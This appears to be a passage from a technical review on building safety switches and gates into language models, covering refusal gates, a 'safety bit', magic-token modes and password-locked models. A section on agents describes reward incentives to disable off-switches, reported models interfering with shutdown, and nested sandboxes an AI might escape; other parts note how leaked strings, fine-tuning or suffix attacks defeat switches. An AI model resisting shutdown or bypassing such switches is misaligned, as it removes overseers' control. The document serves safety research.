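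A designer might label one expert in each layer "the safety expert", hoping it will handle everything about pathogens, and then train the model with the standard objective and load balancing. If routing by topic helps prediction, some expert may specialise in pathogens, but the loss is the same whichever expert does, and text about pathogens may also be split among several experts.

Load balancing makes a dedicated expert even less likely. Kimi K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, so with perfectly even use, each expert would process 1.8% of all tokens. If text about pathogens made up 0.01% of the data and all of it went to one expert, it would be less than 0.6% of the tokens that expert processed. Switching that expert off would therefore mostly remove capabilities unrelated to pathogens.

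Removing the safety expert might not remove the dangerous knowledge. If a developer bars the router from picking that expert, the router picks the one with the next-highest score, which may have learned some of the same material. The other experts that the router picked alongside the safety expert during training also trained on the same tokens.

The designer could try to use the feedback loop behind collapse. If the router sent pathogen text to the safety expert from the start, that expert would train on it, and its router vector would keep moving towards such text wherever the expert helped. None of the experiments above tested this. Even if it worked, the standard objective would not stop other experts from learning about pathogens, and balancing would keep sending other text to the safety expert. Freezing the router would preserve its parameters, as it did for MiMo-V2.6, but training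 the earlier layers would still change the vectors it receives, so the same request could go to a different expert.

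## Does the training data reward using the switch?

If the gate comes after the normalisation, its branches differ, it is far from saturation and a steady gradient reaches it, then it avoids all the obstacles described so far and training will move it. The training data determine which way it moves.

If the second score in the toy network stands for the next word of a text about growing a pathogen, and the branch helps predict that word, then opening the gate lowers the loss. Next-token training therefore opens the gate. The more the branch helps predict hazardous text, the more strongly training pushes the gate open.

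At the half-open setting, an example like this gives the gate's parameter a gradient of −0.25, and an example that calls for refusal gives +0.25. If the gate can't distinguish the two kinds of example and a share q of them call for refusal, the average gradient is 0.25·(2q − 1), so training closes the gate only if q is above one half. In pretraining text, q is close to zero because a textbook passage about pathogens continues with more of the textbook. Refusal training raises q to almost 1 for hazardous requests, which pushes the gate toward closing.

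### Any part of the network can supply the refusal

Refusal training also changes the rest of the network, and once another part has learned to refuse, the gate gets little training signal. Suppose training raises the first entry of x from 1 to 5 while the gate is still half open. Then u = (5, 1), the model refuses with probability 0.982, and the gate's gradient has fallen from 0.25 to 0.009. The model's answers look safe even though the hazardous branch is still half on.

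*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that apply the same layers repeatedly: standard safety training scores the output after one fixed number of repetitions, so the model only needs to refuse at that number. Liu, Li and Wu (2026) report in *Perturbation Probing* that safety-trained models do form internal refusal mechanisms, but in different places depending on the model family: Qwen models concentrate refusal in a bottleneck of feed-forward neurons, Llama models spread it over skip connections, and Gemma models have it behind a normalisation. A designer who puts a gate in one place therefore can't assume that refusal will form there.

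### What a model loses by ignoring a switch

*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a general measure of how strongly data reward a switch. It considers a control signal that a developer feeds to a language model alongside the text. A model that ignores the signal has a higher loss than one that reads it, and the difference per token is

I(Y; F | C) / L

where F is the signal, C is the preceding text, Y is the continuation and L is its length in tokens. The quantity I(Y; F | C), called conditional mutual information, measures how much F reveals about Y beyond what C already reveals.

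Suppose the training data pair each prompt with a helpful answer half the time and a refusal half the time, depending on the setting of a safety switch. Reading the switch then lowers the loss by ln 2, or 0.693, per answer, which is about 0.007 per token in a 100-token answer. Feng and colleagues use paired examples of this kind to train the safety bit in the Safe Transformer. In ordinary refusal data, every hazardous request comes with a refusal whatever the switch's setting. The request alone predicts the refusal, so the switch adds no information and reading it doesn't lower the loss.

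A gate that the network computes from its input C can't add any information about Y that C doesn't already contain. *Steerable by Design* similarly notes that having a model predict its own control signal doesn't lower the loss when it generates text. Standard training can therefore reward an internal gate only for making a useful computation possible or easier to learn.

### An experiment that grew a gate

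The clearest evidence that training data can produce or prevent a gate comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026). Its prompts list short sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after complaints and "bar" after compliments, and end with an unlabelled sentence. A language model can work out the right label from the examples without any change to its parameters. It does this by retrieval, in which attention heads in the upper layers attend to earlier sentences of the same class and copy their labels.

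In pretrained models, a gate controls this retrieval. Early layers detect whether any label in the prompt has appeared twice and encode this as a direction in the residual stream. If no label has repeated, the retrieving heads mostly attend to the first token of the prompt, and the model favours no label. The gate emerged in training, and nobody designed it for safety or any other purpose.

To find out why it emerges, Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch, each with four layers and 3.4 million parameters. The vocabulary had 48 words, each belonging to two of eight hidden classes. A sentence was three words that shared exactly one class. Every prompt had two to six labelled examples and a query, with labels drawn afresh from a set of 32.

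Gao and Gao first used two data distributions, with three random seeds each. In one, half the prompts repeated a label and half did not, but the query's correct label always followed from the examples. In the other, every prompt repeated a label. All six runs learned the task, usually in a sudden jump between 8,000 and 30,000 steps, and learned to retrieve, but none developed a gate. Gao and Gao looked for a direction that separates prompts with and without a repeated label, but it classified new prompts correctly only 45–62% of the time, where chance is 50%. Pushing the network along that direction barely changed its answers.

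Retrieval was always right under both distributions, so a gate that sometimes blocked it could only have raised the loss. Gao and Gao then changed the data so that retrieval was wrong for half the prompts. In those prompts no label repeated, and the correct answer was a random label that had not appeared in the prompt. The other half still repeated a label. The training objective was still plain prediction, with no term for a gate.

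Four of five seeds learned this task, and according to Gao and Gao, all four developed a gate. The direction now classified 81–100% of new prompts correctly. To test whether it controlled retrieval, they pushed the network along it by the average distance between the two kinds of prompt, then compared the effect with that of an equally long push in a random direction. The table gives the margin, which is the log-probability of the matching label minus that of the best other label in the prompt, with results for the random push in brackets.

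| Seed | Direction's accuracy | Repeated label: margin before → after push to close | No repeat: margin before → after push to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 9.1 → 0.7 (7.0) | 1.8 → 1.8 (1.5) |
| 1 | 100% | 9.0 → 1.1 (5.8) | 2.3 → 8.0 (1.8) |
| 2 | 81% | 8.7 → 7.3 (8.2) | 2.0 → 2.9 (1.9) |
| 4 | 99% | 8.7 → 8.1 (7.1) | 2.0 → 4.0 (0.9) |

The push closed the gate in seeds 0 and 1 and opened it, at least partly, in seeds 1 and 4. In seed 2, which trained for half as long as the others, the push moved the margin only about 1 further than a random push did. The main evidence for a gate in that seed is that the model treats the two kinds of prompt differently. Gao and Gao conclude that the direction carries only part of the signal that opens retrieval.

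The gates also didn't shut completely. A margin of about 2 on prompts without a repeat means the matching label was still six to ten times as likely as any other label in the prompt, although training had never rewarded choosing it. Training put little pressure on the model to remove this preference, because the correct answer was a label from outside the prompt and the model could lower the probabilities of all the prompt's labels together. A gate on hazardous knowledge could leak in the same way, leaving the hazardous answer unlikely overall but still more likely than its closest alternatives.

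This is one synthetic task with very small models, and Gao and Gao designed the third distribution after the first two had produced no gate. But the networks were otherwise the same, so the comparison supports their explanation well. A standard objective can therefore be enough for a safety designer if the data include cases where using the branch raises the loss, and a cue that identifies them. Hazardous pretraining text has no such cases, because the branch helps on all of it. Even with the right data, the network may form its gate somewhere other than where the designer built one.

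Ordinary web text seems to contain enough such cases for a model to learn the retrieval gate. Gao and Gao suggest that labels that never repeat are weak evidence of a consistent rule in natural text, so a model sometimes predicts better by not retrieving. OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, still produced a label on 60% of no-repeat prompts after 315 billion training tokens, but on 13% after 839 billion. Each figure comes from only thirty prompts.

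### When either setting works

If the data reward both settings equally, something else determines where the gate ends up. *The EΔ-MHC-Geo Transformer* (Shahmansoori, 2026) describes a small network whose gate γ mixes two branches, one that rotates the input, with weight γ, and one that reflects it, with weight 1 − γ. An auxiliary loss proportional to 4γ(1−γ) is zero when γ is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes the gate towards whichever extreme is nearer.

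In one pair of tasks, the first required a rotation of just under 180° in a single plane, and the second required such rotations in 32 planes at once. The network could fit both tasks with the gate at either extreme. The table shows averages over three seeds, with losses in millionths.

| Starting gate | Final gate | Loss, one plane | Loss, 32 planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 1.000 | 2.15 | 1.22 |
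| 0.50 | about 0.75 | 2.81 | 1.36 |
| 0.18 | 0.000 | 2.52 | 0.69 |

Gates that started off-centre went to the nearer extreme, and the loss was about equally low at both extremes. On the 32-plane task the reflecting branch did somewhat better, yet gates that started at 0.82 still ended fully on the rotating branch. The auxiliary loss can explain this, because at its default weight of 0.1 it adds 0.059 at γ = 0.82, which is tens of thousands of times the final task loss.

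The auxiliary loss can improve a model by pushing its gates to 0 or 1. On another task, predicting long rotations, gates trained without it stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, and the model's loss was 0.00082. With the auxiliary loss at its default weight, every gate settled at 0 or 1 and the model's loss fell to 0.00057. But the auxiliary loss contains no information about which setting is right, so a safety gate at exactly 0 or 1 after such training may only reflect its starting bias.

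The gate behaved differently when the task was to turn every vector into its exact opposite, which the rotating branch cannot do. With 500 training examples, the gate moved to 0.051, close to fully reflecting, and the outputs pointed almost exactly in the right direction (cosine 0.96 with the correct answer). With 10 examples, the gate was already well towards the reflecting side at 0.235, but the outputs pointed in the opposite direction to the correct answer (cosine −1.00). The cosine was still negative with 200 examples. A designer therefore needs enough data that require the switch, and needs to check the outputs as well as the gate.

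### Gates that standard training does learn

Models can still learn to use gates. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites many earlier successes, including LSTMs and GRUs. These recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and use gates to control what they carry forward. Using the gates well directly lowers the loss, because the network has to remember an opening bracket to predict the closing one many steps later, and has to discard other things to make room.

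Qiu and colleagues added sigmoid gates to attention in a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They trained each variant on 400 billion tokens with the usual objectives and found that the gate's position made a large difference.

| Change to the model | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| More attention heads, no gate | 201 | 5.953 |
| Gate on each entry of the attention output | 201 | 5.761 |
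| One gate per attention head | 1.6 | 5.792 |
| Gate on the keys | 25 | 6.016 |
| Gate after the block's last matrix | 100 | 6.017 |

Adding a gate to each head helped about three times as much as adding more heads, with under 1% as many extra parameters. The gate helps because it lets the model compute things it couldn't before. Without a gate, attention applies two matrices in a row, which amount to a single linear map. A gate between them makes the map nonlinear. A gate after the last matrix doesn't separate the two, and it brings almost no benefit.

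The learned gates in the best position were often nearly closed. In the ungated model, an average of 46.7% of attention went to the first token of the text, regardless of what that token was. With gates, this fell to 4.8%. A head that has nothing useful to add can close its gate, so it no longer has to direct its attention to a harmless token.

Training can even set gates to exactly zero, as it did in *SATFormer*. At 1.3 billion parameters, validation loss was 2.139 with the gates, 2.150 with fixed access to the first layer, and 2.152 for a plain transformer. Forcing the gates to zero raised perplexity, so the model does use them. Replacing each gate with its average, which keeps the overall amount of access but removes the selection, also raised perplexity. Some early layers, where most gates are closed, were among the most sensitive. All of these results come from single training runs,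 so the small differences in loss are uncertain.

Training can also close a gate because the signal it controls doesn't help. *The Gate Always Closes* (2026) added an extra signal to frozen vision-language models, which interpret images and text, and trained a gate to control it. In every design that normalised the signal, the gate ended up practically closed, and removing the signal changed test scores by at most 1.5 percentage points. Removing the signal had a larger effect in the design without normalisation, even though the learned gate was only 0.0052.

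In all these cases, the gate's setting helped the model predict, but a safety designer often wants a gate to shut off a branch that improves prediction.

### Has anyone tested a labelled safety gate?

No published study appears to have compared a safety gate trained with the standard objective alone to the same gate trained in other ways. The experiments above are therefore indirect evidence.

*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) attaches small trainable matrices, called adapters, to a frozen language model and multiplies their output by a gate that should open for harmful requests. When it does, the adapters steer the model towards a safer kind of answer. The paper warns that training the gate and adapters together tends to suppress the gate, because closing it avoids the loss that the safety intervention causes. It therefore trains the gate first, using labels, then freezes it and trains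 the adapters. It reports no figures for joint training, so the warning comes from people who built such a gate but is not a measured result.

The toy network suggests one way this could happen. Before the gate can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, an adapter that has learned safer answers for harmful requests also changes the answers to harmless ones. This raises the loss on harmless examples, so each one pushes the gate toward closing. If harmless examples are much more common, the gate may close for everything before it learns to distinguish the two.

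*CLEAR* (2026), another gated design, compares ordinary fine-tuning without a gate, a gate trained only on labels, and two versions of its full training objective. It does not test a gate trained without labels.

### Agents that gain when nobody uses the off-switch

The same problem arises for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and for an off-switch outside the network. These cases involve reward-based training instead of next-token prediction.

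Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task, and there is a 5% chance that an operator will shut it down first. If it leaves the off-switch alone, its average reward is 0.95. If it can disable the switch and lose only 0.01 of its reward for doing so, it gets 0.99. Training that reinforces whatever gets more reward will favour disabling the switch, if the agent ever tries it. This doesn't require the agent to fear being shut down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument, in which a machine that has to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off.

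If shutdown never comes up in training, the reward doesn't distinguish between an agent that would accept it and one that wouldn't. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers what such an agent would do in a new situation where it can choose to shut down. Many goals would have produced the same behaviour in training. If one of these goals favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for any one of n states where the agent could stay on gives another goal that fits the training equally well but favours staying on. The paper proves that the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals, or 90% if n is 9. This fraction counts every compatible goal equally, but training may make some far more likely than others, so it isn't the probability that a real agent will resist shutdown.

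*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises a 2026 evaluation in which some leading language models with access to tools interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. It also describes a 2023 study in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human ratings. Both findings are consistent with an incentive to avoid shutdown, but they don't establish that a model has a lasting goal of staying on.

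*ShutdownMod* (2026) tests only whether agents comply with a shutdown request once it arrives. According to the paper's discussion, an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the request would score as fully compliant. A reward based on the same test would not penalize that manipulation either.

One response is to change the reward so that the agent gains nothing by running longer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents that collect coins in a grid world and can press buttons to extend the game. Their reward, called DReST, trains them to make each possible game length equally likely and to collect coins well whatever the length. Such agents don't prefer longer runs, which removes one reason to resist shutdown. So far, though, this work has been done in a world much simpler than those language-model agents work in.

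Conitzer goes further and proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its fallback. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a similar, earlier model from 2016, in which shutdown has a reward of zero and every other state has a negative reward. The best policy in that model is to shut down immediately if possible, which makes the agent safe but useless. Conitzer's design avoids this by putting the off-switch out of reach of an AI that isn't dangerous.

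It does this with two sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what the AI can do, one inside the other:

1. The AI starts in the inner sandbox, which is deliberately weak. Any capability that would worry its developers should be enough to break out.
2. Just outside is a simple, fast shutdown button, which the AI would want to press.
3. The outer sandbox is as strong as the developers can make it, so pressing the button is much easier than escaping into the world.

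Developers worried about an AI gaining unrestricted access to the web could set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the AI about it. An AI that gained web access would then visit the site. A less capable AI couldn't reach it, so its best option would be to do the work. Unlike an ordinary off-switch, this arrangement doesn't depend on people noticing the danger and being willing to act.

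Conitzer acknowledges several risks. The AI might look for a destructive way to shut itself down, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. It might delay while it changes the world to make its shutdown more certain. People could come to depend on an AI that then reaches the shutdown button. And after each shutdown, developers would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, which would defeat its purpose.

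According to an informal theorem about the design, developers would never create a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold, which Conitzer calls rather strong. The first is that every dangerous set of capabilities has a weaker set below it that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. The second is that developers test an AI between those two levels before building anything stronger. The third is that this AI immediately breaks out and presses the button, and the fourth is that the developers then stop.

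The assumption that the AI will press the button depends on what training rewards. Developers can write the goal into a prompt, but everything else the model has learned also affects what it does. Conitzer gives the example of an AI trained to complete every objective it receives. It might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task, making major changes to the world along the way. If developers instead train the goal in, the agent may only appear to pursue it in the situations they can evaluate.

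## Can labels and paired examples train a switch?

A developer can write training data that reward a network for obeying a safety switch, which ordinary data rarely do. Labels give the right switch setting for each request, and paired examples show the same request answered differently under each setting. The Safe Transformer uses labels first, then pairs.

### A safety bit halfway up the network

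Feng and colleagues at the University of Tokyo inserted a module between the lower and upper layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open chat model with about a billion parameters. For each token, the module computes a score z and sets a safety bit to 1 (help) if z is positive and to 0 (refuse) otherwise. It also produces several unlabeled bits, and a new attention block passes all the bits to the upper layers.

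Feng and colleagues call this an information bottleneck, but information can bypass it. In the second stage of training and in use, the model draws the extra bits at random, so they carry no information about the prompt. The upper layers must therefore get information about the prompt from the lower layers by a route that bypasses the bits, and that route could also carry a refusal.

### Stage 1: training the bit as a classifier

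The first stage teaches the module to recognise unsafe prompts. The label y is 1 for a safe prompt and 0 for an unsafe one, and the loss for each token is

L = −[y·ln σ(z) + (1−y)·ln(1 − σ(z))]

where σ is the sigmoid. The full loss averages this over all tokens and adds a term that keeps the extra bits close to even odds. Feng and colleagues froze the original model and trained only the parts of the module that compute the scores.

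The gradient of this loss with respect to z is σ(z) − y, which contains none of the factors that can shrink the toy gate's gradient to zero. Even when the gate is saturated at z = −10, the gradient is −0.99995 if the label is 1. The loss uses z before the strict threshold is applied, so the threshold doesn't block the gradient and the safety bit doesn't need a straight-through estimator.

The training set had 18,000 safe prompts from a general instruction dataset and 18,000 unsafe prompts from a safety dataset. On held-out prompts, z averaged about +17 for safe prompts and −14 for unsafe ones, with little overlap. At this point the bit classifies familiar data well, but the upper layers have not learned to use it.

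### Stage 2: the same prompt with two answers

For the second stage, Feng and colleagues took 9,000 harmless prompts and used each one twice, once with a helpful answer and the bit fixed at 1, and once with a stock refusal and the bit fixed at 0. One prompt asks about the benefits of data visualisation tools, and its second answer is "This is something I cannot assist with." The loss is ordinary next-token prediction on the answer:

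L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | earlier answer tokens, x, s*)

Here yₜ is the next token of the answer, x is the prompt and s* is the setting the developers chose, regardless of what the classifier would have picked. The developers froze the lower layers and the classifier, and trained both the parts that pass the bits upwards and small add-on matrices in the upper layers.

A two-parameter model shows what the pairing does. Suppose the model helps with probability σ(m), where

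m = v·r + k·s

Let r be +1 for a harmless request and −1 for a hazardous one, and let the bit s be +1 for "help" and −1 for "refuse". The parameter v measures how strongly the request affects the model's response, and k measures how strongly the bit affects it. Suppose v = 4 and k = 0, so the model already refuses hazardous requests and the bit has no effect.

| Training example | Slope for k | Slope for v |
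|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: hazardous request, bit on refuse, refusal | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| Ordinary: harmless request, bit on help, helpful answer | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| Paired: harmless request, bit on help, helpful answer | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| Paired: harmless request, bit on refuse, refusal | −0.982 | +0.982 |

On ordinary data, the average slope of the loss with respect to k is −0.018, because the model gets these examples right without the bit. On a pair, the average slope is −0.5, about 28 times as large. At k = 0, this holds for every value of v, because the two slopes in a pair always add up to −1. No value of v can fit two different answers to the same request, so only k can lower the loss below that of a coin toss.

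Training on labelled bits without pairs can also produce a switch that only partly works. If v and k both start at zero, ordinary data raise them equally. At v = k = 2, the model responds correctly to each ordinary input 98% of the time. But switching the bit to "help" on a hazardous request gives m = −2 + 2 = 0, so the model complies only half the time.

### How well the bit works

Feng and colleagues tested the model on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones worded to sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

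| Model | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Original model, fine-tuned on the helpful answers | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Bit set to refuse | 0% | 100% |
| Bit set to help | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set automatically | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The switch works when the bit is set by hand. The upper layers refused every prompt when the bit was 0 and behaved almost exactly like the original model when it was 1. When a classifier set the bit automatically, the model refused about two-thirds of the safe prompts because the classifier had marked them as unsafe. The classifier's safe and unsafe training prompts came from different datasets, so it could score well by recognising the style of each dataset, without learning what makes a request harmful.

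With the bit on "help", the model still refused 39% of unsafe prompts, so the original model's refusals survived on the route that bypasses the bit. This is a useful safeguard if the bit is set to "help" by mistake, but it also means the switch doesn't fully unlock the model for a vetted laboratory. For anyone who wants to remove a capability, the more serious problem is that setting the bit to "refuse" only filters the answer, and anyone with access to the model's internals can switch it to "help".

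The headline attack success rate of 0–0.7% covers only two of the three sets of harmful questions that Feng and colleagues used. On the third, attacks that added a suffix to the prompt succeeded 18.6–20.4% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the original model and 5.8% for the fine-tuned one. The overall average was about 2.2%, compared with 24.1% for the original model. A model that refuses most prompts that merely sound dangerous would also have a low attack success rate, so these figures have to be read alongside the refusals on XSTest.

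With the module, the model's accuracy also fell from 36.1% to 24.0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 46.2% to 41.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Feng and colleagues blame the lack of mathematics in the training data and possibly the module itself. They tested only this one small model, so nobody knows whether the bit would work as well, or reduce accuracy as much, in a model hundreds of times larger.

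### Swapping the switch between two inputs

The Safe Transformer's developers set the bit by hand during training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, take the value from another input instead, a method they call interchange intervention training. It needs a causal model, a simple program that states which variables should determine the output, and a choice of which part of the network should hold each variable. Each training step then goes as follows:

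1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the value of the chosen part.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but overwrite that part with the recorded value.
3. Train the output to match what the causal model gives after the same swap.

For a gate G, base inputs x and source inputs x′, the loss is

L = Σ loss(N(x, G ← G(x′)), C(x, G ← G(x′)))

where N is the network, C is the causal model and the arrow means "overwritten with". The gradient flows back through both runs. If the loss reaches zero on all pairs, the network provably treats the gate as the causal model does.

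Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. It could serve as a safety gate that closes only if a request is hazardous and the user is unvetted. The first hidden unit should represent the hazard and the second the user:

first unit = 0.45·hazardous + 0.05·unvetted

second unit = 0.05·hazardous + 0.5·unvetted

The gate closes if the two units add up to more than 1. They add up to 1.05 for a hazardous request from an unvetted user and to 0.55 or less for every other input, so the gate is right on all four possible inputs.

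In another swap, the base is a harmless request from an unvetted user, and the source is a hazardous request from a vetted one. Copying the first unit from the source sets it to 0.45, and the second unit stays at 0.5. Both units now indicate danger, so the causal model closes the gate, but their total is 0.95, and the network leaves it open. The network had been relying on the trace that each unit carried of the other input. Six of the 32 possible swaps went wrong this way. One training step on a single swap fixed all six and left the four ordinary outputs unchanged.

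The same method can repair the half-switch from the two-parameter model, where v and k were both 2. If we put the gate's value from a pathogen request into a run on a cooking request, m = 2 − 2 = 0. The causal model's output for this swap is a refusal, so the loss is 0.693. The loss has a slope of −0.5 for k and +0.5 for v, so a step of size 1 gives k = 2.5 and v = 1.5 and lowers the loss on the swap to 0.313. This step shifts control from the bypass toward the gate and leaves ordinary outputs unchanged, with m still 4 for harmless requests and −4 for hazardous ones.

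In the opposite swap, the model runs on a pathogen request with the gate set to its value from a cooking request. The training target is a full answer about the pathogen, so a developer who wants the switch to unlock the model for a vetted laboratory must include that answer in the training data.

### Does swapping work better than labelling?

In the main image experiment, Geiger and colleagues arranged four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the correct output. They kept certain digits out of certain positions in the training set, then put them in those positions in the test set. The causal model has one variable for each digit, and each variable corresponds to a quarter of an early layer. All the networks below scored above 99% on the training images.

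| Training method | Test accuracy | Test accuracy after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 20.6% |
| Labels on the internal variables | 0% | 20.5% |
| New images made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange training plus labels | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange training, no swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Labels alone made no difference. They trained each part of the layer to contain its digit in readable form, but did not require the rest of the network to use that digit as intended. A safety gate trained only as a classifier has the same weakness, which is why the Safe Transformer needs its second stage.

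In the last row, interchange training worked only when Geiger and colleagues also copied digits from one position to another, which exposed the later layers to combinations missing from the training images. Making new images by swapping digits worked nearly as well, so most of the gain on this test seems to come from covering more combinations.

Geiger and colleagues separated the two effects better in a language experiment. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With extra training sentences, it answered perfectly but did very poorly after swaps, so it was not using the intended variable. With interchange training on a middle or later layer, it scored close to 100% both with and without swaps. None of these networks contained a safety gate, but the result shows that a network can give correct outputs without using the intended variable,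 and that training on swaps can fix this.

Swapping the gate can leave some bypasses open. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that the original method never tests the parts of the network that the causal model leaves out, so those parts may still affect the output. They add a strictness loss, which penalises any change in the output when the values of these parts are swapped. In small transformers, these parts had much less influence after training with this loss than after training without it.

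The strictness loss suits tasks that the causal model describes completely. In a chat model, the parts outside the gate must affect the output because they determine what the answer is about. A designer could require that swapping those parts never changes the choice between helping and refusing, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. They note that the guarantee covers only inputs like those in training.

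Strict training can fail even on small tasks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to train transformers on 30 more short programs. The researchers discarded 21 programs because the trained transformer didn't reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses the swapping objective for a different purpose, to train a separate map that locates a feature inside a large language model.

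### Switches placed in the input

A developer can put the switch in the model's input text, as a special string or token, instead of building a gate. Standard fine-tuning can teach a model to obey this switch if the training data include examples of both settings.

In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to respond in three modes. For each prompt, the model wrote a safe and constructive answer, an unfiltered answer and a refusal. A random string in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, indicated which answer to give. They used plain next-token prediction as the loss.

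Across five English test sets, the string for constructive answers produced one 95.8% of the time. The string for refusals produced a refusal 88.6% of the time and a constructive answer otherwise. The string for unfiltered answers worked only 67.8% of the time, partly because some test prompts were harmless and had no harmful answer. It worked 71% of the time on the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

The unfiltered mode is meant for developers testing their own systems. Its only protection is that users can't see or write the string, so anyone who can edit the system prompt could unlock the mode with a leaked string. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) describes a growing line of work on switchable safety modes, some of which use plain-language settings instead of secret strings.

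In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) built a switch by fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on answers that begin with a marker for either refusing or responding. The model predicts the marker itself, so a developer can use the refusal marker's probability as a built-in classifier and choose how high it must be before the model refuses. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the refusal rate for unsafe requests from 99.5% to 100%, but also raised it from 13.3% to 22.8% for questions the model should have answered.

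The model's response didn't always match its marker. The model answered after 29 of 1,048 refusal markers, though many of these responses began with a disclaimer. It refused after 46 of 323 markers for responding (14%). Each training prompt came with only one kind of answer, so the model could also learn from the prompt alone whether to refuse. That may explain part of the mismatch, although Jain and colleagues did not test this.

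Password-locked models show a particular ability only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built them in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to study whether auditors can uncover hidden abilities. The training answer came from a strong model if the prompt contained the password and from a much weaker model if it didn't. Because all the prompts came from a single pool and were otherwise alike, only the password explained the difference in answer quality.

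One password could lock every subject at once, but giving each subject its own password worked less well, especially when the subjects were hard to tell apart, such as mathematics problems grouped by difficulty. A developer who wanted separate switches for vaccine research and weapons research might have the same problem.

Anyone able to retrain the model could also break the locks easily. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden ability. In a small test with models trained from scratch, those locked from the beginning took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, but they could still be unlocked. An input-side switch can therefore control what users of a hosted model see, but it doesn't remove the ability.

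### What the labels cost

Teaching a model to obey a switch takes less work than teaching it when to use the switch. The developer chooses the setting for each example and so already knows the label, whereas deciding whether a request is hazardous takes judgement.

| Switch | Training data | Must someone judge each prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Password lock | 160–240 questions | No |
| Safe Transformer, obeying the bit | 9,000 prompts, two answers each | No |
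| Si and colleagues' strings | about 11,000 English prompts, three answers each | No |
| Jain and colleagues' markers | about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 borderline harmless prompts | Yes |
| Safe Transformer, setting the bit | 36,000 prompts | Yes |

The figure for password locks comes from *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). Its locks on eleven models covered only multiple-choice questions. The sets in the table differ in task and model, so they don't give the minimum each switch needs.

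Interchange training can get its labels automatically if the rule can be written as a program. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), a program computes the right output for each swap. A program can easily apply the rule that a gate should close when a request is hazardous and the user is unvetted, but someone still has to label which requests are hazardous.

If a person sets the switch for each customer, the system needs no classifier and avoids most of the cost of labeling. That may be enough for a vetted laboratory. But a public model has to set its own switch for every request, so it depends on the expensive labels.

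### Inputs that the labels don't cover

Models trained to follow a switch seem to follow it well on new inputs. The Safe Transformer's second training stage used only harmless prompts, yet with the bit set to "refuse" the model also refused every unsafe prompt in XSTest. Greenblatt and colleagues found that password locks extended to subjects absent from the locking data. These results are not very surprising, because "always refuse" and "always answer badly" are simple rules that don't depend on the request.

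Recognising hazards generalises much less well. The Safe Transformer's classifier marked harmless XSTest prompts as unsafe, and it let through many harmful questions once an attacker had added a suffix. Feng and colleagues suggest that those questions differed too much from the classifier's training prompts and that the suffix shifted its score.

A third case is a setting that never appeared in training. Si and colleagues gave a version of their model trained on both English and Chinese data a random string that matched none of the modes. Its English safety score, which counts a refusal as half as good as a constructive answer, fell from 97.5 to 90.8. On English prompts designed to get past safety training, it fell from 94.3 to 83.4. They attribute the fairly safe fallback to habits inherited from Qwen3-8B, but that model scored only 78.3 in English, so the new training must also have contributed.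 Nothing in the training data required a safe fallback, so a developer who relies on one should include examples with missing and invalid strings.

Labels for one kind of request can also change how a model handles others. Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended, and it began refusing about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. The problem disappeared when they added an equal number of similar but answerable questions. In their main experiment, adding one such borderline example for every ten refusals cut the model's refusal rate on questions it should answer from 32.9% to 13.3%, while its refusal rate on unsafe requests stayed at 99.5%. The Safe Transformer's classifier trained on no examples chosen to be borderline, so adding some is an obvious first remedy for its false alarms.

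## Can masking gradients tie a capability to a removable module?

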